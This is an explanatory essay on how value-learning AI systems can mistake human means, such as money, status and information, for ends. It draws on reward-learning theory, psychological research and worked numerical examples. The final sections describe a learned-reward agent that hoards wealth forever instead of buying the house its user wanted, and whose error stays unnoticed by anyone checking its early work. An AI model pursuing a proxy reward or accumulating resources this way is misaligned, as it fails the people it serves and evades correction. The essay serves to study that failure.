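# Value learners that mistake human resource accumulation for an end in itself

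## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or words, and then acts on what it has inferred. Researchers study it because nobody knows how to specify human wishes completely enough for a machine to follow them literally. The inference can go wrong with resources such as money, energy, status and information, which are useful for many different ends. People work hard to acquire resources, mostly for what these let them do. A system that observes this effort may infer that people want the resources for their own sake, and may then keep gathering them long after any person would have stopped.

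People naturally see purpose in movement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, illustrated this with the example of a person at a cash machine in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. An onlooker sees somebody getting money out and pays no attention to the path of their arms and fingers. Russell added that the onlooker can be mistaken, since the person might be stealing the money or acting in a film.

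Even an onlooker who gets all of that right can't tell from what the woman does at the machine whether she wants cash itself or what it will buy, such as dinner at a restaurant that doesn't take cards. An assistant that assumed she wanted cash itself would bring her more every day and count each restaurant bill as a loss, while one that assumed she wanted dinner might book a restaurant that takes cards and save her the walk to the machine.

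### Means and ends, reward and value

Philosophers have long distinguished terminal goals, or ends, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, or means, which a person wants because they help to get something else. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives money as the standard human example of a means. We might seek money to afford a holiday, the holiday to relax, and relaxation to feel good, but we have no further reason for wanting to feel good. David Hume made the same observation in the eighteenth century, in a passage quoted by de Font-Reaulx (2025) in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. A man asked why he exercises will mention his health, and if asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain.

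Helping someone well depends on knowing whether they want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes it and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

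Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible, has an exact counterpart for means and ends. It describes the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function r. The reward function gives each state a number for how good it is in itself, apart from what it leads to. The value function V gives each state its own reward plus the reward that one can expect to follow:

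V(s) = r(s) + γV(next state)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less than earlier reward. If the next state is random, V(next state) is the average over the possible next states. The formula also assumes a way of choosing actions, normally the best one available.

Suppose dinner has a reward of 10, nothing of interest follows it, and γ is 0.9. Holding cash has a reward of 0, because cash is of no use by itself. But it leads to dinner, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Standing in front of the cash machine, one step earlier, has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If every restaurant in town closes, the reward for holding cash stays at 0, but its value falls from 9 to 0, because value, unlike reward, depends on how the world works.

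Terminal goals therefore belong in r, and instrumental goals show up only in V. (The name "value" is confusing here, since a person's "values" in the ordinary sense are closer to r.) For example, Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) assign 1 to a won chess position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. This fully describes what a player who only wants to win cares about, and it gives no reward for keeping the queen. Petersen points out that the chess program AlphaZero nevertheless learned from playing itself that keeping the queen usually helps, and that it would give the queen up whenever doing so won the game.

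### How a system learns a reward function

In chess a programmer can write r down. For most of life nobody can, and so researchers have looked for ways to infer it.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how the person chooses. As Steinhardt and Evans describe it in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the learner starts with a Markov decision process without its reward function, and a record of the states a person was in and the action she took in each. In the Bayesian version, the designer gives every candidate reward function a prior probability. The learner works out how a person with each reward function would act, usually allowing for some random error, and raises the probability of the candidates that make the recorded actions likely. A withdrawal of cash is likely under both "reward for holding cash" and "reward for dinner",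 so a record that ends at the cash machine barely favours either. A record that continues to the restaurant would favour dinner. In principle, the method can therefore separate means from ends if the record is long enough and the model of the person is right.

Learning from pairwise comparisons requires less from the person but relies on more assumptions about her. She looks at two short stretches of behaviour (partial trajectories) and picks the one she prefers. Van Roy describes the usual model, which a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised. The model adds up the reward in each stretch, and a logistic function turns the difference between the sums into a probability of choosing one over the other. Equal sums give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives the stretch with more reward about an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. An algorithm adjusts the rewards to make people's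 actual choices as likely as possible under the model. A second system then trains on the learned reward function, which is a proxy reward because the system optimises it in place of the true one. The model counts only the reward inside each stretch. If a person prefers the stretch that ends with a full wallet because she is thinking of dinner, the model can represent that preference only as a reward for the wallet.

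### The argument in five steps

With these terms the worry about resources becomes an argument that one can check piece by piece.

1. People seek resources.
2. They seek them mainly as means.
3. A value learner can score the resource itself, so that its proxy reward credits having money and not just the things money is for.
4. A system that optimises this proxy then pursues the resource without the stopping points and trade-offs that people show.
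5. A sufficiently capable system does so at people's expense.

The first two steps are empirical claims about human beings. Hardly anyone would dispute the first. The argument depends on the second more than it seems to, and especially on the word "mainly". Some people enjoy status for its own sake, and some are curious with no purpose in mind. To the extent that a resource is an end for somebody, a learner that scores it as one is either correct or wrong only about how much it counts.

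A theorem supports the third step, though it isn't specifically about resources. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people look ahead when they choose, while the learner assumes that they consider only the immediate reward, then enough comparisons between single steps will produce a proxy reward that matches the value function up to a constant. In the example above, the learner would assign holding cash a reward of about 9, when the true reward is 0. The theorem holds for any kind of state, so it would cover having money. Whether people's choices about money fit the model, and whether working systems make this error about money, are still empirical questions.

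Inverse reinforcement learning can make the same error in another way. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could do better, but a few small errors about how the task serves the goal would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent, and selecting only for predictive accuracy would then favour the wrong model. Years of working and saving for retirement follow a similar pattern. Steinhardt and Evans concede that modelling the person in finer detail might reveal her goal, but answer that simpler models have sometimes predicted better than models of the underlying mechanism.

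The same made-up numbers illustrate step four. Suppose the proxy credits holding cash with 9 at every step, the cash can stay in the wallet indefinitely, and no rewards follow dinner. Holding the cash for ever is then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which comes to 90, while spending it after one step is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The optimiser therefore keeps the cash, and the woman never eats. With the true rewards, keeping the cash for ever is worth 0 and spending it after one step is worth 9.

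Marklund and colleagues prove a stronger result for an example with three states, in which mixing even a little of the value function into the reward function (they call this conflation) produces the worst outcome available. They say the theorem covers only this example and leave a general one to future work. Their other illustrations come from video games, an imagined AI therapist and the shutdown of AI systems, and none involves money or any other resource. Applying step four to resources therefore extrapolates from a proven toy case. This is reasonable within limits, since money is easy to hold on to day after day. The point at which people themselves stop accumulating resources is a separate, empirical question.

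Step five is conjecture. It holds only if the system can acquire resources on a large scale, the supply is limited enough that the system's gain is somebody's loss, and operators fail to notice or correct the system. No theorem shows that these conditions will be met. Many arguments for similar conclusions rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different ends have reason to seek the same means. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that reliance in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. We don't need the thesis to explain why a system whose learned end is money pursues money, but the three conditions would still have to be met before the system did anyone serious harm.

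The third step is also only a claim about what can happen, so the argument establishes at most that a value learner might come to pursue resources in this way. Only evidence about real systems could settle how often one would.

### Where the ideas come from

The vocabulary of the debate owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a blog post about goal systems in general. He describes an ideal decision-maker with four parts: possible outcomes, possible actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, someone is deciding whether to give their sister penicillin for pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so these are also the expected utilities of the two actions. Penicillin has no utility in the calculation, because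 only outcomes have utilities, while actions have expected utilities. Yudkowsky compares confusing the two to a type error, which a programming language reports when one kind of data is used where another is required.

In this scheme instrumental value is a shortcut. A planner that has found that B usually leads to C can aim at B without working out the consequences each time, but it has to drop the shortcut when B stops leading to C. Someone who wants to drive to the shop needs to get into the car, but will not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it. People can also open car doors without having a terminal value for opening them. Yudkowsky was correcting people who reason badly about goals, and he did not discuss machines that infer them. He did suspect that the human brain fails to keep instrumental and terminal values apart, so that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives"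 feel like the same sort of belief. If he is right, people cannot always say reliably which of their goals are ends.

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares argued for having machines learn their goals. Told to cure cancer, a very capable system might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because nothing in the instruction rules these out. Soares counts inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches that try to make a system do what its operators mean, but he thinks existing versions fall short. He does not discuss the confusion of means with ends, but he warns of a similar problem. If a system learns from examples of happy people, and no example separates them from human-shaped things that only look happy, it may settle on the latter and build puppets. Money and the things it buys also tend to appear together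 in records of people's lives, so a system that learns from those records might confuse them in a similar way.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learning, in which a machine learns what people want. In ambitious value learning, the machine learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, it learns the subgoals she is pursuing now, such as making an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody. He thinks ambitious value learning is very hard, partly because he doubts that there is always a single fact about what a person wants.

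Christiano's examples of what a narrow learner might learn include "acquiring resources and other influence in the world" and remaining in control of one's AI systems. Such a system could use all its ingenuity to gather resources, which would stay under meaningful human control if its users prefer that. It could also keep collecting data and questioning its users as circumstances change. So a narrow learner and the faulty learner of step three may both record that the woman at the machine wants money. Learning this is an error only if the system then treats money as an end and keeps gathering it when she no longer has a use for it. The narrow approach is weak here because a system that never learned what the money was for cannot work out when the money has stopped serving its purpose, and has to find out from her. Christiano admits that it is unclear whether anything short of ambitious value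 learning can solve the problem in the long run, though he expects good narrow value learning to make it much simpler.

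## What human behaviour shows about money, energy, status and information

The first two steps of the argument are that people seek resources and that they seek them mainly as means to other ends. Psychologists and economists have studied both claims, usually one resource at a time. Their work also bears on the argument's assumption that people stop seeking resources when they have enough.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests telling means from ends by imagining that a thing no longer brings the rewards it used to. If the person loses interest in it, it was a means, and if she still wants it, it has become an end for her. Nobody can run this test over a whole life, because money never stops buying things, but a few experiments come close.

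"Enough" can also mean two things. A resource has diminishing returns if each further unit adds less but more is still better, as with a tenth pair of shoes. It reaches satiation when more adds nothing or does harm, as when a tenth glass of water within an hour makes people feel ill.

### Money

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money starts as a means and becomes an end for many people. He wrote that money in itself is no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. Yet people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things money buys fade. Mill explained the change by association. People come to associate money with the enjoyment it brings, until having it makes them happy and lacking it makes them unhappy. He thought power and fame work in much the same way, except that they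 also give a little pleasure of their own from the start.

Mill needed this explanation because he also held that people desire nothing but happiness. He described money as a part of happiness for those who love it. G. E. Moore considered this a plain contradiction in the *Hedonism* chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. Moore's objection concerns Mill's theory of what is good, and leaves open whether people come to want money for itself. Mill's only evidence that they do was introspection and what he had seen of other people.

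Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, compare the desire for money with drives such as hunger and the care of children, which steer people towards things that matter for survival or reproduction and have parallels in other animals. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for an instinct for it to evolve. Lea and Webley consider two explanations of its appeal. According to Tool Theory, people want money only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for other things. According to Drug Theory, money also excites drives that evolved for something else, much as saccharin excites the taste for sugar without providing energy. Lea and Webley suggest that these drives are instincts to trade and to play with objects.

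Several findings are hard to explain with Tool Theory. People resist new coins and notes that would serve them just as well, and some hang on to foreign or obsolete ones. They think in face values even when inflation has changed what the money will buy. Young adults in Britain thought money was an inappropriate present for their mothers, although it would have let the mothers choose for themselves. In one brain-imaging experiment, the prospect of immediate payment activated areas linked with immediate reward, even though the payment was in tokens for an online bookshop whose books took days to arrive.

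Most of these findings show that people handle money oddly, not that they want it for its own sake. A worker who is delighted with a 5 per cent pay rise when prices have also risen by 5 per cent has misjudged what her wages will buy, but she may still care only about what they will buy. Hoarders fit Mill's description better. Lea and Webley distinguish hoarding from saving for emergencies or investment, and report some clinical support for a link with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Love of money for its own sake therefore seems real but, in its pure form, unusual.

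Other evidence favours Tool Theory. People soon lose interest in a currency that has lost its value, and they took to credit and debit cards quite quickly. Lea and Webley conclude that Tool Theory is inadequate rather than wrong. They grant that with enough ingenuity one could stretch either metaphor to cover all the facts. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a commentary on their article, argues that the distinction between tool and drug is too loose to reveal much about money, since it applies just as ambiguously to sex, food and actual drugs.

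### Earning more than one can use

Experimenters can remove the uses of a resource. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) did this with chocolate in place of money, as described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music and could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. "High earners" needed 20 presses for each chocolate and "low earners" needed 120. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they would eat their chocolates in a second phase and could not take any home.

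Low earners earned 2.5 chocolates on average. High earners earned 10.7 and ate 4.3, so they pressed the button about 214 times when about 86 presses would have earned everything they ate. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, and explain that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

In a second experiment, participants earned jokes that they could read only during a fixed three-minute period, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them all. On average, the best number to earn was 6.6, but participants who began without prompting earned 11.3. Those who first had to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier at the end.

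The surplus was of no use to anybody, so it was not a means. It does not look like an end either, because one question eliminated nearly all of it, and the people who did without it were happier. A value learner can easily miss a third possibility, that people sometimes keep working for something out of momentum. If it had seen only the first phase of the chocolate experiment, in which people put up with an ugly noise to earn ten chocolates, it might reasonably have concluded that they wanted ten chocolates.

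Hsee does not claim that his results carry over directly to working life. Outside the laboratory, people have reasons to earn more than they spend, such as retirement, emergencies and heirs, and the experiments remove all of these. He regards this as a strength, because any surplus people still earn must be overearning. The drawback is that the experiments cannot show how much of anyone's real income is overearned.

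### Where more money stops helping

Some psychologists have asked whether more money stops making people happier beyond a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that average happiness rose with income up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, then levelled off. They used more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked Americans whether they had felt happy, worried and so on for much of the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, usually three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment.

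The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that happiness levels off at about $100,000, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. They suggest that money may be unable to relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement or depression. Above $100,000, happiness kept rising at about the same rate in the middle of the distribution and rose faster among the happiest people. The earlier survey had missed this because its yes-or-no questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

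For the average person, happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. Going from $15,000 to $30,000 went with about as much extra happiness as going from $125,000 to $250,000, an increase more than eight times as large in dollars. Each extra dollar therefore went with a smaller gain as income rose, but the gains did not stop within this range. They were also small, since median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or little more than one point per doubling. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was only 0.09.

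These figures compare different people, so they do not show that raising someone's income would make them happier. *Economic development and emotional well-being* followed 33 European countries over time and found that emotional well-being also rose as a country's economy grew, but made no claim about the cause.

If more money keeps helping most people a little, something else must make them stop earning it. They probably stop because an extra hour of work takes an hour from sleep, children or friends, and at some point the small gain from the money is not worth that loss. People seem to stop mostly because of this trade-off, and only rarely because more money would no longer help them. A learner that recorded the benefit of money correctly but left out what people give up for it would have no reason to stop where they do.

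### Why people save

Economists have found it hard to tell from people's saving whether they want money for itself. Suppose an 80-year-old widow has $300,000 in the bank and lives on her pension and the interest. She may be keeping the money in case she needs a nursing home, to leave to her children, or simply because she likes having it.

According to the life-cycle model, the standard theory of saving, people save while they work in order to spend in retirement, so the widow should be running down her savings. Many older people do this slowly or not at all, and any of the three motives could explain why.

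In *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2010), Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Bailey Jones fitted a model of saving to data on retired single Americans. Out-of-pocket medical costs rose quickly with age, and faster for people with higher incomes. The three economists concluded that much of the saving by better-off old people was a precaution against living long and needing expensive care.

In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), Christopher Carroll argued that the richest households save more than can be explained by any model in which wealth serves only to pay for consumption by savers or their heirs. He concluded that the simplest model that fits the facts is one in which people either want wealth for its own sake or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or social status. Carroll added that the two motives would have the same practical effect on behaviour, but the difference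 matters for a value learner because in the second case wealth is still a means.

Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes argued in 2002 that the precautionary and bequest motives for saving are hard to separate, because the same dollar can serve both. It pays for a nursing home if the saver needs one and goes to her children if she doesn't. On this view, the question of which motive explains a dollar of savings may have no answer.

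A Bayesian learner would run into the same difficulty when it compared two explanations of the widow's bank statements:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(statements if she is cautious) ÷ P(statements if she loves wealth)

If both explanations make the statements equally likely, twenty years of them would not change the odds, and the learner's conclusion would depend entirely on its prior assumptions.

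The learner's conclusion matters to the widow. If she is worried about nursing costs, a good assistant might find her insurance and free some of the money for her to enjoy. If she is saving for her children, it might suggest giving them some now, when they need it most. If she likes having the money, it should leave the account alone. Telling these cases apart would require evidence from outside the ordinary record, such as her response to a new law that made nursing care free, or answers to survey questions about hypothetical situations, which some economists have used for this purpose.

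### Energy

Of the four resources, food has the clearest stopping point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a model of why. They describe the state of an animal's body by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood glucose and temperature. Each has a set point h*, the level at which the body works best. The animal's "drive" D measures how far its body is from all the set points together:

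D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward of eating something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

For a single quantity with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a hungry animal is at 4, so its drive is 6² = 36. A meal that raises the level by 3 lowers the drive to 3² = 9, so the reward is 27. A second identical meal takes the animal to its set point, and its reward is 9. A third overshoots by 3 and has a reward of −9, which makes it a punishment. The reward for the same food therefore depends on the state of the body.

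Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as an animal gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps its body closest to its set points over time. In this model, an animal that pursues food as a reward stays healthy by doing so.

A model of this kind also has to explain why animals act before they need anything. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, ethanol injections lowered animals' body temperature. When a signal came before each injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without an injection, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to correct for the cold in advance, and simulated animals in the model learned to do the same. Similarly, a person might pack sandwiches straight after a large breakfast because she expects to be hungry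 later. An observer would be wrong to conclude that she wants sandwiches regardless of hunger.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and similar cues to estimate how much good a food will do, and that wrong estimates may lead to overeating. People will seek sweetness even when it provides no energy, as they do with saccharin. By Sotala's test, a sweet taste is therefore partly an end, even though the energy it used to signal is a means to staying alive.

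The model applies only to energy inside the body. Firewood, petrol and electricity have no such set point. A household wants them for heat, light and travel and can often store them for a long time, so in those respects they resemble money more than food.

### Status

The claim that people want resources mainly as a means looks most doubtful for status. Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015) and concluded that the motive is fundamental. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone, distinct from power and financial success. People's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much status others give them. People watch closely for changes in their standing, react strongly to threats to it, and prefer groups in which they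 rank higher. Anderson and colleagues found these patterns across cultures, sexes, ages and personalities. They also found that the desire for status is not just a by-product of the need to belong to a group, although some theorists had supposed it was.

"Fundamental" does not mean quite the same as "terminal". The review gives strong evidence that the wish for status does not derive from the wish to belong. But it does not show that people would still want admiration if it never brought them anything else, such as help, mates or a better job. In real life, admiration nearly always brings such benefits. The findings are compatible with Mill's view that fame pleases by itself but appeals mostly because it helps people fulfil other wishes.

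People also pursue money for status. Lea and Webley discuss people whom psychologists call materialists, who look for happiness through wealth and possessions and tend not to find it. They think Tool Theory explains this better than Drug Theory, since materialists use money to obtain status and happiness. A value learner that watched a materialist might identify money as his end, although he wants it mainly to impress others. If it assumed the same of people in the Pacific Northwest societies that held potlatches, it would be badly wrong, because hosts at these ceremonies gained standing by giving their wealth away.

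Status depends on other people, so the desire for it probably has no natural limit, unlike the desire for food. Somebody at the top of her circle can lose standing because a rival has done well, even if she keeps everything she owns. *Income and Well-Being* similarly reports that earning more than others was associated with more positive emotion, while a higher income in itself was associated only with less negative emotion. Pursuing status also puts others at a disadvantage, since not everybody can be ahead.

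### Information

Most information is useful. A surgeon, for example, orders a biopsy because she will use the result to decide whether to operate. To test whether people want information for its own sake, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016, *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*) set up a lottery in which the information had no use.

In each round participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over one by one from whichever of two sets they chose. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the other, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only if the participant won. They told participants that the result was already fixed and that their choice could not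 affect it. Anyone who cared only about money should therefore have refused to pay even 1 cent to learn the result a few seconds early.

The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative set in 44 per cent of rounds and gave up almost 3 per cent of their possible winnings to do so. When the information was free, they chose it well over half the time. They chose it less often as the price went up, but some still paid 5 cents. A second experiment with 40 other people gave nearly the same results. The researchers had separated information from its usual rewards, and people still wanted it, which makes this the best evidence that a resource can be an end in itself. The sums were small, though, and the drop in demand at higher prices shows that participants were weighing information against money.

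It is less clear exactly what the participants wanted. Bennett and colleagues explained the choices with a model in which people dislike being uncertain for long, which fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than a model in which they cared only about money. But they point out that a model in which people like information would predict exactly the same choices. The two motives could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Somebody who dislikes uncertainty might avoid lotteries, while somebody who likes information might enter more of them just to find out what happens. An assistant with data only on these choices could not tell which motive it was serving.

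A later experiment makes it harder to explain people's willingness to pay for information entirely by dislike of uncertainty. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes, and still paid 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain.

Bennett and colleagues suggest a reason why people might value information for its own sake. In everyday life it is often impossible to know in advance whether a piece of information will be useful. Someone who simply likes finding things out will collect useful knowledge without having to estimate the value of each piece first. If that is right, curiosity exists because information is a good means to other ends, although a curious person experiences information as an end in itself.

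### How a means becomes an end

Sotala's theory accounts for changes of this kind in general. He defines human values as concepts that summarise situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person then values for their own sake. He suggests that the brain records its value function at least partly in feelings, so a concept that has often led to something good comes to feel good. Bad feelings spread in the same way, so a man who has been attacked in a particular street may feel fear when he thinks of walking there. Mill described much the same process, without the mathematics, as "association".

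Evolution gives a reason to expect such a process, because animals cannot observe how many descendants an action will bring them, so natural selection has to make useful things rewarding in themselves. Sotala cites a simulation in which agents could do nothing to improve their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them during that time for practising simple skills they would need later. The agents therefore pursued practice as an end, although the simulation's designer saw it as a means to fitness.

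This complicates the division between reward function and value function. On Sotala's account, people's values, including their ends, grow out of the value function. If he is right, some of the things that the learner in Marklund and colleagues' theorem supposedly mistakes for ends will have become ends for people.

Sotala calls his theory a preliminary conjecture and admits that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. He concentrates on things that people like and leaves aside those they want without liking, such as the object of a compulsion. The distinction matters for people who hoard money or press a button for chocolates they will never eat, because they want these things but may not like them. Choices can mislead even more directly. In a task that Sotala describes, a child points at one of two trays of sweets and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the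 tray with five sweets, although they understand that this gets them only two. A learner that trusted their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer sweets.

The evidence supports the first step of the argument and a modest version of the second. People seek money mostly for what it does for them, but some also want it for itself, and we cannot tell from the records of the very rich how many do. Food is mainly a means to a healthy body, and the body limits how much a person can eat. It is hard to defend the claim that people seek status and information mainly as means. So a value learner can make two kinds of mistake. It can treat a means as an end, for example by continuing to accumulate money for a woman who only wanted to buy dinner. It can also treat an end as a mere means, for example by refusing to buy Bennett's participants the early news they were willing to pay for, or by advising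 a retired amateur astronomer to sell her telescope because her hobby produces nothing.

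## How reward learning comes to score the resource itself

A value learner can mistake a means for an end even when it has plenty of data and the person answers honestly. A made-up example with numbers small enough to check by hand shows how.

### A saver and a house

A woman with no wealth is saving for a house that costs 3 units. Each day she can work and add 1 unit to her wealth, wait and leave it unchanged, or give up on the house for good. Once she has 3 units, she stops working and can buy the house. She gets a reward of 10 on the day she moves in. The example ends when she moves in or gives up. All other rewards are 0, so she gets no reward from having money and doesn't mind working for it.

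As in the dinner example, the discount factor is 0.9, so each day further from the house multiplies the value by 0.9.

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth 0 | 0 | 6.561 |
| Wealth 1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Wealth 2 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Wealth 3 | 0 | 9 |
| House | 10 | 10 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 |

Her best plan is to work for three days and buy on the fourth. Suppose a machine will manage her money and must learn her reward function by showing her pairs of short clips and asking which she prefers.

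### Two models of how people choose

The usual model of comparisons, which counts only the reward inside each clip, can be written as:

P(she picks clip A) = σ(rewards in A − rewards in B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. We can call this the sum-of-rewards model. Suppose both clips start at wealth 2. In clip A she works and reaches wealth 3, and in clip B she waits and stays at wealth 2. Neither clip contains any reward, so the model predicts she will be indifferent between them. A real saver would usually prefer clip A because her wealth goes up.

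Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a more realistic model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). It adds up the rewards along the clip but scores the last state by its value, which includes everything the person expects to come later:

score of a clip = rewards before the last state + V(last state)

P(she picks clip A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

In this look-ahead model, clip A scores 9 and clip B scores 8.1. The difference of 0.9 gives her a 71 per cent chance of choosing the clip in which she works. V stands for what she expects, so her choices also depend on her beliefs, including any false ones.

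### What the learner infers

Suppose the saver chooses as the look-ahead model describes, while the learner assumes the sum-of-rewards model. She prefers working to waiting 71 per cent of the time. Under the learner's model, only a difference in reward can explain this, so it concludes that the reward of wealth 3 is 0.9 higher than that of wealth 2. At wealth 3 she prefers buying to waiting 73 per cent of the time, so the learner infers that the reward of the house is 1 higher than that of wealth 3. At wealth 2 she almost never gives up when she could work, and from the exact frequency the learner infers that the reward of the state after giving up is 9 lower than that of wealth 3. If the learner sets the reward of the state after giving up at 0, its inferred rewards match the value column of the table.

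According to the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, this happens in general, and the proof is short. Take two clips of one step each that start in the same state s₀ and end in the states s₁ and s₁′. The reward of s₀ appears in both clips and cancels out, which leaves:

the person's probability of picking the first clip = σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

the learner's prediction = σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′))

Here r̂ is the learned reward function. With unlimited data, the best-fitting r̂ predicts the frequency of every choice exactly, as r̂ = V does. The logistic function gives different probabilities for different inputs, so any other perfect fit must have the same differences between states as V. The learned reward is therefore the value function V plus a constant.

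The theorem requires each clip to last a single step and both clips in a pair to start from the same state. The comparisons must also link all the states together. If the saver never compared buying the house with anything else, for instance, the learner could not tell from the data how the house's score relates to the other scores. The learner needs unlimited data and must be able to give each state any reward, and the true reward must depend only on the state. The person must also choose exactly as the look-ahead model describes, including its random errors.

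Marklund and colleagues judge a way of acting by its long-run average reward, without a discount factor, so V measures how much better or worse than average a state's prospects are. The saver's discounted values can replace this V because the proof does not depend on how V is calculated. It also does not require V to be correct. If the saver wrongly believed that a particular lottery ticket would win her the house tomorrow, the learner would give the ticket a reward of 9.

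Real comparisons rarely meet these conditions, and clips usually last longer than one step. Suppose that in one clip the saver works twice, going from wealth 1 to wealth 3, and in another she waits twice at wealth 1. Under the look-ahead model, the clips differ by 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. If the learned rewards were exactly the value function, the learner would predict a difference of 2.52, because it would count the progress at wealth 2 as well as at wealth 3. It therefore has to learn different rewards. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value. The next calculation shows that a mixture can be harmful too.

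### What the machine does with the learned reward

The machine now plans with the learned reward function. For three days it does what the saver would want, because each extra unit of wealth raises its daily reward. Anyone who checked its work during those days would find nothing wrong.

On the fourth day the machine can buy the house. Waiting at wealth 3 forever, at 9 a day, is worth 90, and buying is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, so the machine never buys. The calculation is the same as for the cash in the wallet, but that example assumed the reward of 9, whereas here the learner has inferred it from the choices of a woman who wanted only the house.

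The learner correctly gives the house 10, the highest reward on its list. But the house gives its reward only once, while wealth 3 gives one every day. Resources are particularly vulnerable to this error because a state one step before a reward has a value of 0.9 times that reward, so money scores nearly as high as the best thing it can buy. Unlike a purchase, money can receive that score again the next day.

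The error would have the same effect even if the learned reward were only 20 per cent value and 80 per cent true reward. Wealth 3 would then give a reward of 1.8 a day, so waiting for ever would be worth 18 and buying only 10.8. Making the machine less patient would not help much either, because with the full learned reward it would buy only if it gave tomorrow less than a tenth of the weight it gave today.

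A machine that considered only the next step would buy, because buying leads to a state with a score of 10 and waiting leads to one with a score of 9. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) points out that developers trained ChatGPT and several other systems as if each reply were a complete task. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though a conversation has many turns. A learned reward that is really a value function does little harm when used this way, since it makes sense to choose the reply that leads to the most promising state. It becomes dangerous when developers use it to train a system that plans over many steps.

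### Rewarding progress without harm

Engineers who write reward functions by hand have long known about this problem. They often reward progress as well as success, because an agent that gets frequent rewards learns faster. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues mention, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to its destination. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it got closer.

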